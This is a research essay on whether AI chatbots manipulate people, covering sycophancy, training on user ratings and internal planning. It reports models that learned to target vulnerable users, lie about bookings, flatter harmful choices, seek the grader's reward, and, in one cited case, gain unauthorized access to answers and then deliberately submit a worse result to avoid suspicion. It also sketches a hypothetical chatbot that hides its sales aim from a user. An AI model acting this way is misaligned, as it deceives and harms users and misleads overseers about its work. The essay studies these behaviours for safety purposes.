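In the conversations about a risky choice, training added up the ratings across both turns, which gave the model an incentive to change what users did as well as to please them. Suppose cautious advice earns a rating of 7 in the first turn and 5 in the second, while encouragement earns 6 at first and 9 after the user has taken the risk and enjoyed it. Encouragement has the higher total, 15 to 12, so training would favour it, whereas training on the first rating alone would favour caution.

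The model can learn this without foreseeing the second rating, because training assigns credit to the first reply after the conversation is over. The trained model may then encourage people out of habit. This is an example of Carroll's earlier point about the length of time over which training counts rewards.

Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour when they trained on conversations of up to ten turns rather than one or two, although a longer horizon should strengthen the incentive to manipulate. Training on the longer conversations also became unstable. They attribute these results to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

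The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

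I suggested earlier that when developers train away a tactic, a planner may switch to another, whereas a habit should stop. The booking result shows that this test works only after training has ended, because ongoing training can select a replacement tactic even if the model does not plan.

The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, and the model that targeted 2% of users looked no worse than the original. These benchmarks gave little warning because their prompts seldom contain the cues that bring out the behaviour.

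These results show what training can do with exploitable feedback, but they don't measure how many people would give such feedback. Williams and colleagues admit that their set-up for risky choices is unrealistic. They argue that a small vulnerable minority is plausible, and cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that training on ratings can produce models that mislead real people. That study did not involve targeting individuals, though, so the evidence that a chatbot would learn to single out vulnerable people still comes from simulations.

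### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI said the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

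OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of the GPT-4o update. The company trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

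Changing the weights on the reward signals can reverse which response training favours. Suppose that, for the woman who has stopped her blood-pressure tablets, the main signal scores a correction 1 point above a congratulation, and the user-feedback signal scores the congratulation 2 points above the correction. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the correction leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the congratulation leads by 0.2 points. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that lead, as the formula from the previous section shows. These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

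Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small trial with real users also went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researched related problems but had no sycophancy test in its release process. It decided to trust the users who liked the new model over the testers who had doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

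The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its replies are good for anyone. The year before, Wen and colleagues had warned that human ratings could lead developers to believe a model was improving when it had only become more convincing.

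OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend after the release. Late on Sunday, it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update.

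OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models before release, and adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy.

It also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This could help, since people may regret following flattering advice. But counting rewards over a longer period also strengthens the incentive to change users, as in the simulated conversations about risky choices. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot's praise might report being satisfied for years. Whether the longer measure is safer depends on whether it captures how people's lives are going or only how much they like the chatbot.

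The GPT-4o update is the best public evidence that training on user approval can change the behaviour of a widely used chatbot, but the evidence that approval caused the change is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published results from removing the update's changes one at a time. It had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Nothing in the company's accounts suggests that GPT-4o worked out how anyone would react.

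### Learning what the grader wants

Later research has found that reinforcement learning can also make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its judge, or grader, wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, often an automated process. They point out that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing a grader at all. It is reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does.

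Ordinary behaviour can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards what the developers want. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on invented documents that made opposite claims. One set said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

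The researchers used fine-tuning rather than a statement in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The models came from intermediate stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of o3's training run | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (points) |
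|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late model's behaviour depended heavily on its belief about what the grader would reward, whereas a habit of finishing tasks no matter what would have produced similar rates under both beliefs. In coding tasks, the team used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The models again followed the grader more as training went on, while the effect of disagreements between other authorities changed comparatively little. It is therefore unlikely that later models had just become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

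Here the researchers changed the model's belief about the judge, and the model adapted. The experiments with simulated users lack this kind of evidence. In the four-level scheme, the adaptation suggests at least one-step prediction, since the model has to connect its belief about the judge with the likely reward for each action. It doesn't require a longer plan. Some models write out such predictions. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

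The o3 checkpoints are not the finished model that people talked to in MindGames. The finding also may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on the open model OLMo 3, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect, possibly because OLMo 3 is much less capable than o3. The measurement also becomes harder as models improve, because some recognise the contrast between users and graders as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

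### Why training might favour a model of the judge

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version for reinforcement learning, in which a model's possible replies play the part of the population. For a small change under the idealized formula in the previous section, the simplest version is

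change in the share of replies with a trait ≈ covariance of the trait and the reward / β

If a share p of replies has the trait, the covariance is p × (1 − p) × the difference in average reward between replies with and without it. Suppose 30% of a model's arguments contain invented statistics, and those arguments score 0.1 higher on average than the rest. With β at 1, training raises their share by about 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 2.1 percentage points.

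A trait can spread during training without earning higher scores itself, if it often accompanies one that does. For example, raters may like detailed arguments, and invented statistics may spread because detailed arguments often contain them. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", and their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. A similar process could have produced the convincing fabrications in Wen's study, although nobody has tested that.

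Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the ones that spread unwanted traits.

Training can select for reasoning about the grader. A habit such as citing statistics earns rewards only where statistics impress the judge, whereas asking what the judge wants can earn them everywhere. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough. Each time its starting probability falls tenfold, diversity must grow by roughly the same factor for reward-seeking to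 win. This is a hypothesis from a toy model, but it would help explain why a long and varied training run might teach an AI about graders when a narrow one teaches it only habits.

Approval-based training could follow the same course. At first it would favour replies that please almost everyone, as in Wen's study. If the model could tell its judges apart, training would favour different replies for different people, as with the simulated users. With enough variety among judges, a general ability to work out what each one wants might bring more reward than many separate habits. No experiment has followed one model through all these steps. The best evidence for the last step comes from the o3 run, which trained capabilities rather than the ability to please people.

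A model can also learn about an automated grader without learning about the person in the conversation. For example, a coding model could learn exactly what a test script checks and nothing about its user. When the reward comes from users' thumbs-up, however, the judge and the listener are the same person, so whatever the model learns about its judge is also a listener model. Researchers could test for this by adapting Højmark's method to a chatbot trained on user feedback. They would give two copies of the chatbot opposite beliefs about what a certain kind of user rewards, and check whether the copies started treating those users differently.

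## Whether models trained this way plan internally

People who write persuasively often plan, so a network that learns to predict their writing might learn to plan too. If so, the models in these experiments may have been working out their effect on listeners inside the network, where transcripts don't show it. The absence of a separate program searching over replies would then be only weak evidence that the models weren't planning.

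In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text is harder than writing it. Suppose somebody posts a list where each line gives the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to pick the primes and multiply them. A model predicting the line from left to right sees the product first, so it would have to factor that number to predict the primes. An imitator would only need to produce a list that looked right, but pretraining penalizes a model unless it gives a high probability to the actual numbers. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers, but uses the example to show that a predictor may need more ability than the author it predicts.

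The same reasoning applies to persuasion. A fundraiser may decide which story will move donors before writing a letter. A model trained to predict the letter's text will do better if it can work out what the fundraiser wanted readers to feel, so pretraining rewards anything that helps it reconstruct the fundraiser's thinking, possibly including a representation of the reader.

This is a strong argument about what training rewards, but it doesn't establish how the trained network works, as a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are also predictors in a sense, of what they will see and hear next, and nobody concludes from this that people can't plan. So the training task doesn't settle whether a network plans. Yudkowsky also notes that a network has a fixed number of layers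 in which to predict each word, even if the author took days over the text. That makes the task harder, but it also favours shortcuts, because a network that can't repeat an afternoon's deliberation in a couple of hundred steps may learn what such deliberation usually produces.

Models may be able to plan about people's minds without doing so when they persuade someone. Even if they do plan then, their success may not depend on it, in which case they could also persuade without planning.

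### Search results stored in a chess network

Chess allows a clean comparison because researchers can train a network on the output of programs that plan explicitly. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. The 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing without parallel processing. The team then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates from the position and the move alone.

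The program has the network score each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining the opponent's replies. The British persuasion experiments chose among 12 drafts in much the same way. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for DeepMind's AlphaZero using search. Only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain this score.

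Much of what Stockfish had found by searching was evidently stored in the network's weights, in a form that worked on new positions. The network was weakest where a player needs to stick to a plan. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves score close to 100%, and the network has no record of what it was working toward one move earlier. It sometimes switched between ways of winning until the game ended in a draw. To fix this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them scored above 99%, so the network's games did involve a little search.

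Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to copy Stockfish's preferred move. These solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks of the same size that learned to score moves. Much of the gap seems to come from the amount of data, since each position provides only one move to copy but around 30 to score. Copying moves is more like imitation training, while scoring them is more like the reward model that predicted opinion change.

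### Look-ahead inside another chess network

A network that plays well without an external search might still be looking ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, again with the engine's usual search switched off. Leela's developers had trained the network on the results of an earlier version's search, so it learned largely by imitating a planner, although the same layers also learned to predict who would win.

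The team selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The network represents each square of the board separately, which let the researchers look for traces of the rook's move while the network was still choosing the knight's. They found three:

- They replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered board, a method called activation patching. Doing this to the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average factor of about 6.6, enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. The most sensitive of the unrelated squares had a much smaller effect.
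- One component of the network often passed information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controlled this link to zero would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A simple classifier could read the later move from the network's activity 92% of the time. On an untrained copy of the network it managed 15%.

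Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play at a time. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network also processes alternative lines, and weak signs that it processes moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves.

As the objection predicts, a network trained on a planner's choices learned to look ahead. This is good evidence that imitation training can produce planning, but, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. Chess has fixed rules and a fully visible board, whereas a persuader can't see a listener's beliefs and can only guess at the reply.

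A network can also find the right plan and then not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but the later layers put more weight on safety, and the winning move was usually part of a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from a preference for reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

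Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where the correct answer is sometimes readable in the middle layers before sycophancy overrides it. So even if researchers found a plan inside a persuasive model, they would still have to show that the plan determined what the model wrote.

### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from poetry. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported that candidate rhymes were already present in the model's internal activity at the break between the lines, and that Claude wrote the second line to end in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only near the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit" in the model's internal activity, Claude wrote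 a line ending in "habit" instead, so the early choice of rhyme shaped the words before it.

In an online discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gave a simpler example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" rather than "A", it must already have settled on a word that begins with a vowel. Training on next-word prediction therefore rewards a little planning, even without training on approval. But Claude had also been trained on approval, so the rhymes don't show how much planning imitation produces on its own.

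Planning a sentence is also different from planning its effect on someone. To end a line in "rabbit", Claude needs to represent the word it is writing towards, but not how the reader will react. A model could likewise choose the conclusion of an argument in advance and build towards it without predicting whether the listener will agree. Nobody seems to have traced a plan about a listener's reaction inside a model during a persuasive conversation.

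### Planning what other people will believe

There is better evidence that models can plan about minds when a task requires it. Slater and colleagues reversed the false belief task by giving models a belief to produce and letting them send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change the objects' state. To make a character wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model might let them see the machine there, send them away and then move it.

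The team also tested whether models could answer questions about what characters in matching stories believed. The table gives results, calculated from the study's counts, for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced all the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
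| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Four of these models were similarly good at reporting beliefs, but only GPT-5 was as good at causing them. It was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. A model's ability to report what somebody believes is therefore a poor guide to whether it can plan to change that belief, which fits the distinction between associative and planning theory of mind.

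False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high, though the gap was much smaller for GPT-5. Success also fell as the number of beliefs to produce at once rose, and GPT-5 completed only 60–70% of the tasks that combined three or more basic goals. Models' results varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, even though the underlying problems were the same. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may lack a single general ability and rely more on associations between words.

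These tasks are evidence that at least one model can plan about minds, but they are much simpler than persuasion. The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe whatever they see, so the model never has to overcome an objection or find out what anyone wants. The study also doesn't show how GPT-5 solved the tasks, or whether it would try to change anyone's beliefs without being told to.

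### Predicting how far a conversation will move someone

A persuader that plans needs to predict how listeners will respond. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this using conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as encouraging spending or dependence on AI. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

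The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 20 points, while predicting the average change for everyone would have given about 22. Adding details of the participant's background and personality made no consistent difference.

Some of the correlation may not depend on the model understanding the conversation. The predicted and actual changes are both measured from the same first rating, and people who start near the top of a scale have little room to move up. A model that guessed a final rating of 60 for everyone, whatever the conversation, would predict falls for people who started above 60 and rises for those who started below it, and would often be right.

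The paper's abstract describes the models as underestimating how far people move, but its detailed results are more mixed. The average change was 3.3 points. Without the personal details, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5, Llama 3.1 70B 6.1, and DeepSeek-V3.1 3.2. With the details, DeepSeek-V3.1 underestimated the change.

The models had an easier task than a persuader does, because they could read everything the participant had written in reply. Their weak predictions are therefore some evidence that models don't persuade by accurately predicting each listener's reaction. But a persuader only needs to predict which of several possible replies would work better on the same person, not the exact change each would cause. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether models can do this. They also used fairly old models, and newer ones may predict better.

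There is less evidence on whether models use such predictions when persuading people. The MindGames bot's choices and the reward-seeking in earlier versions of o3 both suggest that o3 could predict a reaction, but neither shows that it did so when talking to people.

### Removing the plan and measuring the loss

To test whether success depends on planning, researchers would have to add or remove it while keeping the rest of the system the same. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a planning procedure to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The procedure infers what the listener wants, then what the listener believes, and then chooses a strategy, drawing on examples from earlier dialogues. Judges found the resulting system more persuasive than GPT-5 in 43% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26%.

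That is a surprisingly good result for such a small model, but it is weak evidence that the planning caused it. Only six volunteers talked to the systems, and the team didn't measure whether any of the volunteers changed their minds. The live test also didn't include Qwen3-8B without the procedure. The stored examples might have helped just by showing the model what good persuasion looks like.

The British experiments came closer for a search outside the model, since the Llama models were about a quarter less persuasive without the selection among drafts. A similar experiment could test planning inside a model. DeepSeek R1 would be a reasonable choice, since its weights are public and it did well in MindGames when it could see the bot's knowledge and values. The experiment could go as follows:

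1. Find the planning. Researchers would record the model's internal activity just before it replies and look for signals that predict how the listener will respond. They would then swap these signals between conversations, as Jenner and colleagues did between chess positions, and keep only those that change which argument the model chooses.
2. Remove it. They would suppress these signals and delete any predictions about the listener from the model's written reasoning. For comparison, they would make equally large but unrelated changes to another copy.
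3. Check the removal. The altered model should do much worse against the MindGames bot when it can see the bot's preferences, but still write fluently, get its facts right and make as many claims as before. The comparison copy should do about as well as the original.
4. Measure persuasion. Researchers would randomly assign people to talk to the original model, the altered model, the comparison copy or a neutral chatbot, and compare their changes of opinion.

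If the original model and the comparison copy both moved people by 10 points and the altered model moved them by 9, planning would account for about a tenth of the effect. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 22 points, as in Shen's study, the researchers would need about 7,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss, or 1,900 for a two-point loss. That is a large sample, but the British experiments had more than 42,000 people.

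Finding no loss would be convincing only if the MindGames check had worked, because a network may be able to make the same prediction in other ways. Even then, the model might plan differently with people than with the bot, so the researchers should also test whether any signals of the listener's response remain in the human conversations.

How much removing the plan weakens persuasion may depend on the subject. On a broad policy question, one set of facts may persuade most people, so a model may do nearly as well without a plan. With the woman who stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets, an argument that addresses one possible reason for stopping won't help if she stopped for another. The experiment should therefore include conversations in which listeners have different private reasons for the same decision, since being unable to plan around those reasons should reduce a model's persuasiveness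 most there.

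## What follows for the risk of manipulation

Nobody has yet removed planning from a model and measured how much less persuasive it becomes. Without that result, developers and regulators still have to decide how to prevent manipulation, and one tempting option is to build systems that never search over outcomes.

### The case for removing search

The reasoning goes like this:

1. AI is dangerous because, while it runs, it searches for actions that lead to the outcomes it favours.
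2. A system that doesn't search in this way can't steer people.
3. So removing the search removes the risk of manipulation.

The claim that search is the source of danger has serious defenders. Byrnes expects search over outcomes to produce, by default, the "ruthless sociopath" of his title, while Cohen and Hutter describe imitation learning in their title as "probably existentially safe". According to *MONA* (2025), which proposes a way to train agents without rewarding long schemes, an agent trained this way "does not have any reason to learn to use opaque strategies". But Byrnes, Cohen and Hutter are writing about catastrophe, and they can make their arguments without assuming that a system without search can't influence anyone. People add that assumption when they extend the arguments to manipulation.

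The conclusion depends on what "steer" means. If it means moving people's beliefs or choices in some direction, the evidence is against the premise. Davinci was nearly as persuasive as working propagandists, Llama models with only imitation training changed people's minds in conversation, and open models were already sycophantic before preference training began. The GPT-4o update affected far more people than any of these, but is the weakest evidence of the four because little is known about what the model computed. None of these cases rules out every kind of internal planning, though davinci had no particular listener to plan about.

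"Steer" could instead mean bringing someone to a chosen end and adjusting whenever they drift off course. A system without any search probably can't steer anyone in this sense, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. If a chatbot congratulates the woman on stopping her blood-pressure tablets and she stays off them, her risk of a stroke goes up whether or not the chatbot was aiming at anything.

Defenders of the argument can reply that influence without planning is limited and can be corrected, whereas a system that plans adapts. A habit can only reproduce tactics that the training text contained or the ratings rewarded, and developers can remove it without resistance from the system. OpenAI, for example, began replacing the flattering version of GPT-4o with the older one within days.

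This reply is mostly right about a single conversation with a finished model. It is less reassuring about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because all of them are exposed to the same habit at once. Developers also have to notice a habit before they can correct it, and OpenAI's tests missed this one. The simulated booking conversations also showed that continued training can replace one bad tactic with another, even if the model doesn't plan. Still, the reply gives a good reason to worry more about planners, which could do things a habit can't.

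### What planning would add

Suppose a company runs a chatbot to sell a herbal remedy, and a woman talks to it every few days. She tells it she feels fine, but the tablets made her dizzy, and she is embarrassed that she stopped taking them.

A planner would question her to find out about the dizziness, because the sale depends on it. In MindGames, o3 was poor at this kind of questioning. A planner could also wait. It might give her useful advice about sleep and diet for two weeks, and mention the remedy only once it had her trust. It would hide its aim, perhaps by presenting the remedy as an afterthought. If she called herbal medicine nonsense, it would drop the subject and return to it later by bringing up the dizziness.

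There is some evidence for parts of this. The Mythos model that submitted a worse answer to avoid looking suspicious was reasoning about how it would appear, but to a grader rather than a customer. Nobody seems to have shown a model pursuing a hidden aim with a real person over several weeks and changing its approach when the person resisted.

A chatbot that merely flatters would praise the woman for stopping the tablets. If her doctor then persuaded her to take them again, it would praise her for that too. Its influence is easier to undo because it isn't steering her toward a particular outcome and so doesn't work against the doctor.

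Flattery's influence is also easy to miss because it can push users in opposite directions. If half of a chatbot's users lean towards stopping a treatment and half towards continuing, and flattery pushes each half 5 points further the way it was already leaning, the gap between the halves grows by 10 points but the average opinion doesn't change. An experiment that compared only averages would show no effect.

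### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most persuasion experiments consist of one conversation about a subject the researchers picked. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot, then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

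Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow this margin. Even at the top of the range it allows, 0.12, the covert effect would be only a third of the open conversation's effect.

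Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for politics, but the average effect of 0.034 depends on both how often the policy came up and how well the covert arguments worked when it did. If the policy had come up with one person in ten and the arguments had moved each of them by 0.34, the average would be the same. People talk to chatbots about their health, work and relationships more readily than about economic policy, so covert influence on those subjects could be larger.

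The experiment also tests planning only weakly, because the chatbot's task was to argue when an opportunity arose. A planner with eight weeks could have created its own opportunities.

Evidence from a real election points the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterms of November 2026 and found few. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The polling comparison is weak evidence, because many things can make polls wrong and an advertisement isn't a conversation. The reply rate is better evidence, and it fits the argument in Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*,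 that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where AI beat champion debaters, the participants had already agreed to talk.

Getting people's attention is much less of an obstacle when they come to a chatbot with a decision to make. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a real catalogue and picked an e-book to keep. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, far more than when sponsored books only appeared among the options. Concealment was evidently not essential, since more than half still chose a sponsored book when they were warned that the chatbot would promote certain products and those products were labelled "Sponsored". The stakes were low, though, and participants who had been steered valued their books about as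 much as the others did.

### Flattery and the choices people make

A flattering chatbot easily gets onto the right subject, because it responds to whatever view the user brings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the best-known experiments on how this affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models contradicted that judgment 51% of the time.

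Next, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot either to flatter about as often as commercial models do or not to flatter. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain these differences.

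People rated the flattering replies as about 9% better, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this trust and stated willingness to return. Participants also reported what they intended to do about their conflicts, not what they later did, so some may have apologised anyway.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, so their result could mean either that the flattering chatbot hardened people's views or that the other one softened them. To tell which, an experiment needs a third group that talks to no chatbot.

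Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people choices from a set of 30 tasks that economists commonly study, such as dividing money between investments or between themselves and a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to an AI or didn't, and then made their decision. The researchers defined polarization as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. This measure would detect an effect of flattery that an overall average can hide.

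The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. Even so, talking to it brought people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, and it significantly increased polarization in only one of the 30 tasks. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% thought the AI would push people further apart.

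When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap in raising arguments doubled to 59 points, and the moderating effect shrank until choices were about as far apart as without any chat. They attribute the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect to useful information in its advice, which outweighed the advice's one-sidedness. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot did make people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

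This suggests a way to read Cheng's result. Advice from a chatbot tends to move people away from their first inclination, and flattery weakens that effect. Much of the harm would then be lost benefit. Someone who might have apologised after honest advice doesn't, and ends up roughly where they would have been without the chatbot. That loss is still serious for the woman with high blood pressure. But the economic tasks are very different from a quarrel with a friend, and no one has run the version of Cheng's experiment that would settle whether this reading is right.

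The two studies also had different results on whether people like being flattered, but they made different comparisons. Cheng's participants preferred a chatbot with a normal amount of flattery to one with none, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found a chatbot with a lot of flattery less useful and less enjoyable than one with a normal amount. People may like about as much flattery as they currently get, which would give companies little reason either to add more or to remove it.

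Results on political opinion are mixed. Rathje and colleagues titled their 2025 paper *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, that study covered four highly polarized issues and found that standard models had no effect, but that models made explicitly sycophantic or the opposite sometimes shifted the attitudes people reported.

### Agreement compared with argument

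The difference between Cheng's and Kalla's results reflects how much the subject came up more than whether the chatbot agreed with people, as in Cheng's study, or covertly argued against them, as in Kalla's. Cheng's shift of one point on a seven-point scale after a single conversation looks much larger than Kalla's 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks. But Cheng measured people's view of a personal conflict immediately after they had discussed it for eight rounds, whereas most of what Kalla's participants asked their chatbot presumably had nothing to do with the policy.

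*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compares disagreement and agreement more directly in a small experiment. In it, 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or gave both sides. Opinions shifted for 59% of people in the disagreeing group, 33% in the agreeing group and 31% in the balanced group. The difference between the disagreeing and agreeing groups wasn't statistically significant. The measure also favours disagreement, because someone who becomes more certain of the same view may not count as having changed their opinion.

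There is no good evidence that agreeing with users influences them more within a conversation than covert persuasion does, and some evidence that it influences them less. But flattery can reach more people, because nobody has to instruct the model to flatter, any user who voices an opinion gives it something to agree with, and people come back for more. Covert persuasion requires an operator with a goal, a user who raises the subject, and arguments good enough to overcome a view the user already holds. Flattery is therefore the more likely source of harm from everyday chatbots, even if each instance does less harm.

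### Rare cases in real conversations

Averages can also hide harm concentrated in a few people. If one user in a thousand moved by two standard deviations and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.002 standard deviations. An experiment the size of Kalla's would include about one such person per group and couldn't detect the effect.

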